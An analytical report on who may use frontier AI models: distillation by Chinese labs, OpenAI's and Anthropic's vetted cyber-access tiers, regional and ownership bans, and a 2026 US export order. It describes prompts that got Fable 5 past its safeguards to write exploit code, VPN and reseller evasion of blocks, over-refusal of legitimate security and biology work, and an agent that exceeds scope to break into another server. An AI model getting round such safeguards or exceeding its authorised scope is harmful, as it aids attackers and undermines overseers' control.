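### Security or commercial protection?

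The companies present distillation as a danger to national security. Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards against use for cyberattacks or bioweapons, and that foreign labs can pass these models on to armies and surveillance agencies. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, connects the practice to export controls, which have left Chinese developers short of computing power. Copying is one of several ways to make up for the shortage.

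OpenAI and Anthropic also have an obvious commercial motive. Chinese developers give away models that are good enough for many customers, or sell access to them at low prices, and the two companies would lose less business if those models were worse. Anthropic used its February findings to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. In its November report, OpenAI also endorsed tighter controls, and legislation that would let the US government identify and sanction foreign copiers. In July, Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reported that pressure from the two companies had prompted Trump administration officials to threaten sanctions. Yet OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the problem could also be solved with technology. If he is right, the case for sanctions is weaker than OpenAI's lobbying suggests.

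The companies that complain about "free-riding" also trained their own models on huge amounts of text whose authors had never agreed to it, which makes their complaints hard to accept without question. The cases aren't identical, since copiers open fake accounts and break a contract they accepted, while much of the training text was on public web pages. But a novelist whose work was used without permission might not think this difference matters much.

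The security argument can still be right despite these motives, and OpenAI's experiment gives it some support. A company can have such motives and also care about security. But the motives are a reason to check the companies' descriptions of the threat more independently than has been done so far. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers objected in July 2026 after US officials accused Moonshot of stealing intellectual property to build its Kimi K3 model. The researchers said there was no evidence for the claim. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation and said specifically that Moonshot had used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5.

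DeepSeek had answered part of the charge against it a year earlier. In a 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, its researchers acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said they had not deliberately included such material at that stage. Their account is plausible for a model trained on the open web, though it doesn't address Anthropic's later report about accounts linked to DeepSeek's staff.

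### How much of China's progress comes from copying?

The accusers disagree about how important distillation is to the labs' progress. The US agencies call it the core of the six companies' strategy. Anthropic says the labs' advances depend on it "in significant part". Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, calling it "part of the reason" for their rapid progress. Some of the researchers in Shen's article pointed instead to technical innovations in Kimi K3 that Moonshot had developed itself.

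Anthropic's numbers suggest that the copying contributed more to some companies' models than to others'. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to train its small models in 2025. They might have improved particular skills, but they seem too few to have been the core of a model's training. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about 16 times as many as those 800,000 examples, enough to shape much of a model's later training. Neither comparison is conclusive, because a few thousand well-chosen examples can be more useful than a million careless ones, and Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own service.

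A lab that copies another model still needs a capable student model to train, chips to train it on, and engineers who can tell good data from bad. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as companies get better at stopping distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If copying is the core of the Chinese labs' strategy, their progress should slow once American companies cut them off. The crackdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic might have tested this, but the reported move to Gemini means the supply hasn't stopped.

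## Who may use models with strong hacking or biology skills?

Copying a model takes thousands of answers, but a hacker may need only one, so limits on volume and searches for linked accounts do little to keep a model's most dangerous skills from people who would misuse them. OpenAI and Anthropic instead run trusted access programs, which make access to these skills depend on who is asking. Ordinary customers get a model that refuses some security and biology work, while customers who pass a review get one that refuses less.

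### The same request from a defender and an attacker

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example. Suppose Ana sends it with the code of a payment program she maintains, so that she can fix whatever the model finds. A thief who has obtained the same code could send the same request and use the answer to break in. Anyone can type "my", so the word doesn't prove that the code is theirs. Skills that are equally useful for protection and harm are called dual-use.

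A company that looks only at the text of the request must either refuse both people, which blocks Ana, or answer both, which helps the thief. A more accurate classifier wouldn't solve this, because the request doesn't show who owns the program, whether the owner has agreed to the test, or what the person will do with the result. If the company knows Ana's name and employer, it can check some of this. It can also make her promise to test only systems she has permission to test, and it knows whom to hold responsible if she breaks the promise.

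Vetting makes it less likely that a user is an attacker, though it can't reveal intentions, and a security professional can also be a criminal. Suppose that one in 50 ordinary users who ask for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) is an attacker, but only one in 5,000 vetted users is. Answering 10,000 such requests from each group would help 200 attackers among the ordinary users and two among the vetted users. A company can therefore reasonably answer a vetted user's request and refuse the same request from an ordinary user.

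### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its strongest model for security work at the time. Individuals could verify their identity to reduce refusals, and teams that needed a more permissive model could ask for an invitation. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 14, 2026), OpenAI announced that it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model trained to refuse less security work, which was available only to users in the highest tiers.

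OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives two examples of how the tiers differ. The first prompt was a request for an exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, software that many websites run on. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 either triggered a warning or offered safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. The second prompt was a request to use the exploit to run a harmless command on a live website. GPT-5.5 declined even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a tool for the attack and used it successfully on a test server.

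The second request is more dangerous because the website could belong to anyone. The address doesn't show whether the user has the owner's permission, so at this level OpenAI relies heavily on having vetted the user well.

In August OpenAI reorganized the tiers under Daybreak, the name of its suite of security products. Daybreak Blue covers most defensive work, and Daybreak Red covers more aggressive testing. The two tiers act on different kinds of refusal. Some refusals come from classifiers that screen requests outside the model, and others come from the model itself, because its training taught it to decline. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explained that Blue removed the outside screening for GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model, but that the model would still refuse some requests. For Red, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less.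 It then measured how often each option completed advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack:

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on this test, which OpenAI built from requests well beyond the routine work that Blue is for. It may still be useful for that work, but a researcher who needs working exploits for such attacks would get little from it.

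These percentages measure how willing the models are to help, not how skilled they are. The specialized model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which tests turning known flaws into working exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a harder exploitation test with the standard step limit, and at finding flaws and writing them up. So in August, Red mostly gave users permission to do things that OpenAI's general model already had much of the skill to do. The general model's safeguards therefore matter a lot, because someone who gets around them could get much of the same help without applying for access.

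The gap in skill may have widened since. On November 5, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* calls the model "a major leap in security research." OpenAI rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity, one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber.

### What OpenAI's applicants have to show

Individuals have to secure their accounts before OpenAI will verify their identity. As of mid-November 2026, Ana would need an eligible paid plan, Advanced Account Security and a physical security key. The key has to send OpenAI signed information about its model, and a passkey stored on her phone doesn't count. Only then could she start the identity check, which includes a government ID and know-your-customer checks, according to Biometric Update. She must also be at least 18 and live in a supported region. OpenAI first planned to require hardware keys from September 1 but later gave existing members until October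 1.

The order makes sense because a trusted account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. If Ana's account stops meeting the security requirements, she can lose her approval and have to verify her identity again, but she keeps her ordinary ChatGPT account.

To apply for access to OpenAI's Daybreak, a company describes its security capabilities, the defensive work it plans and the accounts it will use. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator has to submit it. Buying a large contract doesn't guarantee approval. Once OpenAI approves the company, an administrator chooses which employees or API projects can use Daybreak, and users also have to switch it on for their requests. For GPT-6 Cyber, the company needs separate approval and has to list the network addresses its API requests will come from, as a precaution against stolen keys.

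OpenAI listed these terms at the end of November:

| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Not applicable | Individuals, companies, governments | Businesses only |
| Typical work | Reviewing and patching code | Malware analysis, incident response, sorting reported flaws | Advanced security tests, controlled vulnerability research |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
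| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Blue users get fewer refusals only on older or weaker models, unless their organization also has Red approval. OpenAI has said it is working to extend the benefit to Astra, but in late November an independent researcher who had passed every check still got the ordinary safeguards on OpenAI's newest models. In August OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals. By November individuals could no longer apply for Red, the higher tier, although a few had access as an exception.

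Approved users may use Daybreak only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't resell it or build it into a product for customers. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect the vetting to prevent all misuse. It keeps some safeguards in place even for Red users and monitors what they do.

### When an ordinary user's request looks risky

OpenAI has tried several ways of handling risky-looking requests from people without trusted access. Early in 2026, it sometimes sent these requests to an older model, GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. The customer still got an answer, but from a model less capable of causing harm.

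By late June, some requests to GPT-5.6 led to an extra automated check instead. The user waited while it ran, then received either the answer or a notice that OpenAI couldn't show it. OpenAI said users could retry with a faster, weaker model that didn't use the check. If an account had recently sent many risky-looking requests, OpenAI could check every request from that account to the stronger models, including harmless ones. More such risky requests could extend this period, so a security researcher without trusted access might find the service slow for quite a while.

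When suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke an API customer's access to its most cyber-capable models, possibly for the customer's whole organization, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. If the customer labels each request with a code for the end user who made it, OpenAI can instead suspend only the end user responsible, after human review and warnings. With these codes, the maker of the homework app could lose one curious pupil rather than all 100,000. Suspensions appear to last seven days, based on OpenAI's instructions, but customers can ask support to restore access sooner.

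OpenAI acknowledges that it sometimes flags legitimate defensive work. An engineer with 16 years of experience in server infrastructure wrote in a blog post on bubbles.town that Codex displayed a cybersecurity risk warning and a link to the trusted access program during work on a script to detect malware. The engineer complained that the classifiers "do not distinguish intent from content", which is a fair description of the dual-use problem.

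### Biology

Researchers face a similar problem in biology, where a question about what makes a virus spread more easily could come from someone developing a vaccine or someone planning an attack. OpenAI runs the same kind of extra check on biological requests, and in June it said that eligible researchers at approved organizations might be able to apply for trusted access. Unlike in the cybersecurity program, individuals apparently could not apply on their own.

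AI companies have good reasons to be stricter about biology than about hacking. A software company that learns of a flaw can often send its customers a fix within days, so finding flaws early helps defenders. No one can protect a population against a new pathogen that quickly. An institution also has laboratories, safety officers and records that an AI company can ask about, whereas a lone applicant may have only a degree certificate.

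Strict safeguards also block ordinary science. Anthropic changed the biology safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model after the June release, which substantially reduced false positives, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2*. This suggests that the original safeguards had wrongly blocked a lot of biologists' work.

### Mythos for a few, Fable for everyone

Anthropic at first gave access to a much smaller group than OpenAI did. In early April 2026 it released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, only to participants in a defensive initiative called Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had judged no existing safeguards good enough for a public release, and that only a handful of organizations got access.

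Even with this short list, at least a few unauthorized parties got access to the model, according to *Openai daybreak security ai* on thevergetoday.pages.dev, apparently a copy of an article from The Verge. A company that gives a dozen organizations access also has to trust their employees, contractors and computer systems.

On June 9 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology requests. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Anthropic removed some of those restrictions from Claude Mythos 5, which it released to a small group of partners. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the limits on Fable's users unprecedented.

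When a Fable user's request falls into a sensitive area such as cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the system may send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and is supposed to tell the user, according to legost.in's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. OpenAI earlier used GPT-5.2 in a similar way. legost.in also reported that Anthropic would keep business customers' traffic with these models for 30 days for safety purposes, which customers with confidential data may not want.

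Anthropic has since widened access. It runs a cyber verification program for security professionals whose legitimate work its safeguards would otherwise block. On November 9, it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again as two versions of one model, and organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. In seven months, Anthropic had moved from giving access to a small circle of partners to accepting applications, even though a US export-control order interrupted access to the first pair of models in June.

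Every Fable customer is using a model with Mythos's abilities, so only the safeguards keep those abilities from the public. If the filters are too weak, vetting the Mythos customers achieves little. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The pause will last until Anthropic has better systems for flagging harmful use, according to Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026).

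Amodei announced a separate delay in the same essay, and some coverage treated the two as one. Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the main purpose was to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Amodei could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with the company's progress by January.

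Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. The pause on general release is consistent with that view, and Anthropic presumably gives up revenue while it lasts. But the pause still allows releases to selected organizations. If it lasts long, vetted organizations may be the only outsiders able to use Anthropic's newest models, and who gets vetted would then matter much more.

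### Google, xAI, Microsoft and Meta

Google released Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users in late October 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A limited launch can serve many purposes, such as finding faults or rationing computing power, and differs from a trusted access program, in which applicants prove who they are to get looser safeguards. Google came closer to such a program in April 2025, when it offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model, to selected organizations and professionals who requested it for research.

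xAI, which makes Grok, raised the possibility of tiered access in its 2025 risk management framework. It suggested that it could reserve a future Grok's full functions for trusted parties, partners and government agencies. Microsoft has for years required customers of its Azure cloud to apply before they can loosen the content filters on OpenAI's models. Meta gave up this option for the Llama models whose weights it published.

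Cloud platforms complicate vetting too. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access through other companies' platforms, where it can see less about the user and the purpose of a request. It offers Daybreak through Amazon's cloud, but the models it listed there in November were older ones, GPT-5.6 Sol for Blue and GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red.

### How much of a head start do defenders get?

The main argument for vetted access is that it lets defenders use models with strong hacking skills to fix many flaws in old software before attackers have such models. OpenAI expects many companies to offer these models soon, including some with downloadable weights that nobody can control. Attackers will then find flaws much faster.

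Some evidence suggests that the models find serious flaws. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to examine V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that an attacker could combine. One allowed an attacker to read and overwrite memory that should have been off limits. OpenAI reported both vulnerabilities to Google, which issued a fix. The company also found more than 400 flaws in the kernel, or central program, of a popular operating system. These flaws could give an attacker greater control of a computer. OpenAI reported these results itself, but Google's fix is good evidence that the V8 vulnerabilities were real. The technology chief of the security firm SpecterOps, an early tester, said that in under a day the model had finished work that earlier models hadn't resolved in weeks.

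A flaw remains dangerous until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. Four hundred reports could occupy a kernel's maintainers for months, and many open-source projects depend on volunteers. In April, OpenAI reported that Codex Security, its tool for finding and repairing flaws, had helped fix more than 3,000 critical or high-severity ones. The company also helps fund Patch the Planet, an effort with the security firm Trail of Bits to help open-source maintainers handle flaws that AI tools find, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

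The head start may also be short. Axios noted that Anthropic went from a handful of Mythos users to a public version in less than three months. Fable's safeguards should have kept most of the hacking skills out of attackers' hands, but other developers' models may lack them. Three months is long enough to fix the worst flaws in a browser that updates itself, but too short for a hospital to replace software that its supplier no longer maintains.

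Vetting also doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions. OpenAI warned in August that models with fewer safeguards are risky because of misalignment as well as misuse. An honest tester could ask an agent to examine one server and find that it had broken into another. OpenAI recommends isolating the agent from sensitive systems and reviewing its actions, and says it trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope a researcher sets.

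### Who gets left out?

Restricted access tends to favor large organizations. Anthropic began with a few selected partners, and OpenAI keeps its strongest security models for businesses. A small firm may have to compete with an approved one while using a model that keeps refusing the same work. OpenAI has replied that defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". One of its remedies is a partner program, begun in June, that lets approved security vendors use the models in services for their customers. Accenture is among the partners OpenAI has promoted.

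This helps a hospital that would never apply for Daybreak itself but already pays a security company. It helps that company's smaller rivals less, because it gives the partners another advantage to sell. OpenAI's support for open-source projects is a better answer to the objection. By April it had provided free security scanning to more than 1,000 of them and committed $10 million in API credits for defensive work.

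A related complaint is that private companies end up deciding who may defend themselves. OpenAI itself wrote in April that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised to use clear, objective criteria and to automate decisions over time. Its November terms don't fully keep that promise. They include objective tests, such as age and identity, but OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a matter of judgment and will usually favor a famous security company over a newcomer. As with OpenAI's other identity checks, support staff can't explain or overturn a rejection.

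Independent researchers have the most specific complaint. Many people who find and report software flaws work alone, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI can reply that individuals have been able to join since February, and that a paid plan, a security key and an ID check are modest requirements. That reply is reasonable for most defensive work on the models Blue covers, but it doesn't help researchers who live in unsupported regions or whose work requires Red.

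OpenAI has a reason to keep individuals out of Red, since a company has more to lose from misuse and can supervise its staff. But OpenAI could give proven researchers another way to qualify, for example by considering their record of responsibly reporting flaws or accepting a sponsor such as a university. It has already made exceptions for a few individuals, so it doesn't regard the risk as unacceptable in every case.

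Approved users can lose access through no fault of their own. In November, OpenAI apologized for a technical error in its verification process that had led it to remove access from some individual Blue accounts. It invited the affected members to reapply under its current requirements, but did not guarantee approval.

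## How do nationality, location and ownership decide who gets access?

Some access rules depend on where a request comes from, who owns the customer or, for 18 days in June 2026, the user's citizenship. These rules apply regardless of what the user has done or plans to do. For example, a security researcher in Moscow can't join OpenAI's trusted access program, even with a perfect record, because OpenAI doesn't support access from Russia.

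Checks on location, ownership and citizenship require different information. A company can estimate location from data it already has, such as the customer's network address and the country of the payment card. To judge ownership, it has to know the customer's shareholders, and often the shareholders of those shareholders. To judge citizenship, it needs documents from every person who uses the model, including people it doesn't deal with directly.

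The same person can also pass one test and fail another. The table shows how Anthropic's location and ownership rules, and the wording of a US government order from June 2026, would apply to five invented users.

| User | Location rule | Ownership rule | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| American consultant visiting Shanghai | Blocked | Not affected | Blocked, because the order covered every foreign destination |
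| Chinese student in Berlin | Allowed | Not affected | Blocked |
| Engineer in Singapore whose employer belongs to a Chinese company | Allowed | Blocked at work | Blocked |
| Ana, if she were a Portuguese citizen in Boston on a work visa | Allowed | Not affected | Blocked |
| Chinese citizen in California with permanent US residence | Allowed | Not affected | Allowed |

### Where does the request come from?

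OpenAI's list of supported countries omits China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) noted. Anthropic excludes companies based in the same four countries, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) reported that many Chinese developers initially got around OpenAI's list of supported regions by using VPNs and other means. In late June 2024, OpenAI emailed developers that it would take further steps to block API traffic from unsupported regions starting July 9. *US' OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China* (Shi, 2024) reported that this would affect Hong Kong and Macao as well as mainland China.

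Checking the location of each request is stricter than checking it only at sign-up. A developer from Shanghai could open an account while traveling and then run the software at home, but a company that checks each request's IP address can catch this. It can't easily catch a developer who rents a server in Singapore and sends requests through it, because they then appear to come from Singapore. CNAS scanned the internet for two programs that resellers commonly use and found unusually many copies in Hong Kong and Singapore. Blocking ranges of addresses isn't practical, since ordinary businesses use the same cloud providers. One reseller, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" alongside its normal operating expenses.

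The block also caused trouble for people who wanted to comply. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who received OpenAI's warning and tried to stop the traffic. He used several API keys for different projects and didn't know how to tell which key the traffic was coming from.

OpenAI didn't explain the timing of the block. Bloomberg mentioned growing pressure from Washington and the covert influence operations that OpenAI had reported cutting off that May. The Chinese developers Alibaba and Zhipu AI immediately encouraged OpenAI's users to switch to their products, so the block probably sent some business to OpenAI's Chinese rivals.

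### Who owns the customer?

A location rule doesn't stop a Chinese company from setting up a subsidiary in Singapore and buying access there. In September 2025 Anthropic tried to close this gap by barring organizations whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported region, wherever they operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). The ban includes any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions.

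Anthropic's main reason was that laws in countries such as China can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It argued that companies find this pressure hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff prefer. A subsidiary might therefore use Claude to build something that ends up serving a foreign military. Anthropic also mentioned distillation.

The argument is strongest for large technology companies. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* listed ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among those the rule could affect. The argument is weaker for, say, the Singapore branch of a Chinese restaurant chain that wants help with its menus, but the rule treats both kinds of company the same way.

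OpenAI restricted sales to China a year before Anthropic did, although Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's rule the first such limit by a US AI company. Anthropic's rule was new because it tested ownership, so it also applies to companies based far from China. An executive told the Financial Times that Anthropic expected the rule to affect its revenue.

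Whether a company exceeds the ownership limit can depend on how indirect ownership is counted. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Ireland. Multiplying the two shares gives the Chinese company 36% of the Irish firm, which is below the limit. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the Irish firm. The US Treasury has a similar 50 percent rule for sanctions and counts ownership step by step, so it would treat the Irish firm as owned by the Chinese company. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify a method, but its focus on control suggests that Anthropic would do the same.

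A joint venture owned equally by a Chinese and a German company isn't "more than 50%" Chinese-owned, although the Treasury's rule would cover it. The 50% clause also counts only shares held by companies, so a London startup wholly owned by its Chinese founder would fall outside it unless Anthropic decided that the firm was under Chinese control in some other way.

Anthropic would need to know who each customer's shareholders are to apply the rule reliably. On its help page, Anthropic says it asks businesses for a registration number but doesn't mention owners. It could use the number to find a public record, but many registers don't list shareholders, and those that do may show only another holding company. Anthropic may ask some customers for more than the page describes. If it doesn't, the rule mostly gives it grounds to close an account once it learns who the owner is. A company that loses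 its account this way can still go to a reseller such as CloseAI, which claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients.

### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. On June 12, it received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The restriction also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

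Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was turning off both models for all customers, including Americans. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Amazon researchers had found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

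Anthropic considered this an overreaction. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it named rival models in the comparison, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so others could contradict it. It warned that if recalling a model over one narrow bypass became the general standard, it would stop nearly all new releases by the leading developers.

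Citizenship was also a poor test for the danger that Lutnick described. An American criminal could use the bypass just as well as a foreigner, and a foreign intelligence service wouldn't open an account in its own name. Commerce may have relied on citizenship because export-control law, which is built around foreign countries and people, let it act within days.

### Can answering a prompt be an export?

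Under US rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", because that person could take the knowledge home. If a company in Ohio shows an Indian engineer the controlled design of an engine part, the law can treat this as an export to India, even if the engineer never leaves Ohio. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

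The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. According to Lawfare, such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. The department had often sent these letters to companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described extending export controls to AI models and access to them as unprecedented.

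A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. Fable users type prompts and read the answers, but never receive the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release. It compares the model to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, although a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the original source code from it.

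Mayer Brown adds that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

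Commerce could reply that distillation makes a model different from ordinary cloud software, because outsiders can use the model's answers to reproduce some of its abilities. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that a single answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. This might work for an answer about missile guidance, but Lutnick's letter restricted whole models and didn't identify any such item. The critics seem to have the better reading of the existing rules.

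Jeffrey Kessler, the department's export-control chief, told a House committee in July that no interagency review took place before the order and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Members of Congress had earlier asked, in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law sets out for controls on emerging technologies. On June 23 an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which left a court with much less reason to settle the question.

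### Why didn't Anthropic block only foreigners?

Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It could have blocked requests from users abroad who didn't hide their location, but the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Most users had never shown an identity document. Those who had might have used a driver's license, which Anthropic accepted and noncitizens can hold.

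Even checking everyone's passport wouldn't have been enough. If Ana had shown a Portuguese passport, Anthropic would have known that she was a foreign citizen but not whether she was also a permanent US resident, in which case the order wouldn't have applied to her. Anthropic would have needed to see her immigration papers too.

The problem was even harder for business customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that compliance might extend to internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that passes requests to a controlled model. A bank's coding assistant might send Fable requests from programmers in a dozen countries, but Anthropic would see only the bank, so the bank would have to check its own staff and contractors.

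Commerce partly lifted the restriction on June 26. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, a second letter removed the license requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations "and their foreign national employees", and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counted more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on the list.

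The new arrangement was much easier to follow because Anthropic only had to recognize the approved organizations, which it could do, and their employees' citizenship no longer mattered. But Fable 5 stayed off, so the arrangement didn't help the public. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, after the administration asked it to but without an export-control order.

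Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised to give the government early access to important new models for testing, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

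*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the withdrawal letter lets Commerce reinstate the license requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change. None of Anthropic's announced changes would help it check citizenship, so if Commerce sent the same order again, Anthropic might well have to shut the models off for everyone a second time. CyberScoop quoted Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, on "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

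### Did the order lead to Anthropic's ID checks?

Anthropic's help page already described its identity checks on April 13, two months before the order, according to a copy on Diffchecker. The copy from June 21, nine days after the order, describes the same checks and accepted documents. These dates don't support the idea that the order created the checks. It was natural to connect the two because Anthropic's revised privacy policy, with its new section on identity documents and face scans, became news within days of the shutdown.

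The privacy policy also appeared soon after the order. Lutnick's letter arrived on Friday evening, and ThePrint's *Claude maker Anthropic to ask some users for govt-issued IDs* (2026) covered the policy by Monday, June 15. Anthropic was probably already working on the policy before the letter arrived, though it could have written a new one over the weekend. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's spokesperson told reporters the ID policy was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout".

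The design of the checks also suggests that they aren't meant to sort users by citizenship. A company with that aim wouldn't accept driver's licenses or limit the checks to a small number of accounts. It would also need to check businesses, but Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* noted that the revised policy left out Team, Enterprise and API customers.

The order could still have influenced later changes. Anthropic added business checks to its help page that summer, soon after learning how little it knew about the people behind its business accounts. But it gave no reason for the change, and business checks also help combat fraud and enforce the 2025 ownership rule.

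### What does the law require?

China imposes the clearest duty on providers to identify users. Its rules on "deep synthesis", a term that covers AI-generated text, images and video, took effect in January 2023. Providers must verify a user's real identity, for example through a phone number, before letting them publish material. Chinese phone companies must register numbers to real people, so a provider there learns much more about a user's identity from a texted code than OpenAI does. The EU's AI Act imposes no general duty to identify a chatbot's users. Child-protection laws mostly concern a user's age rather than their identity.

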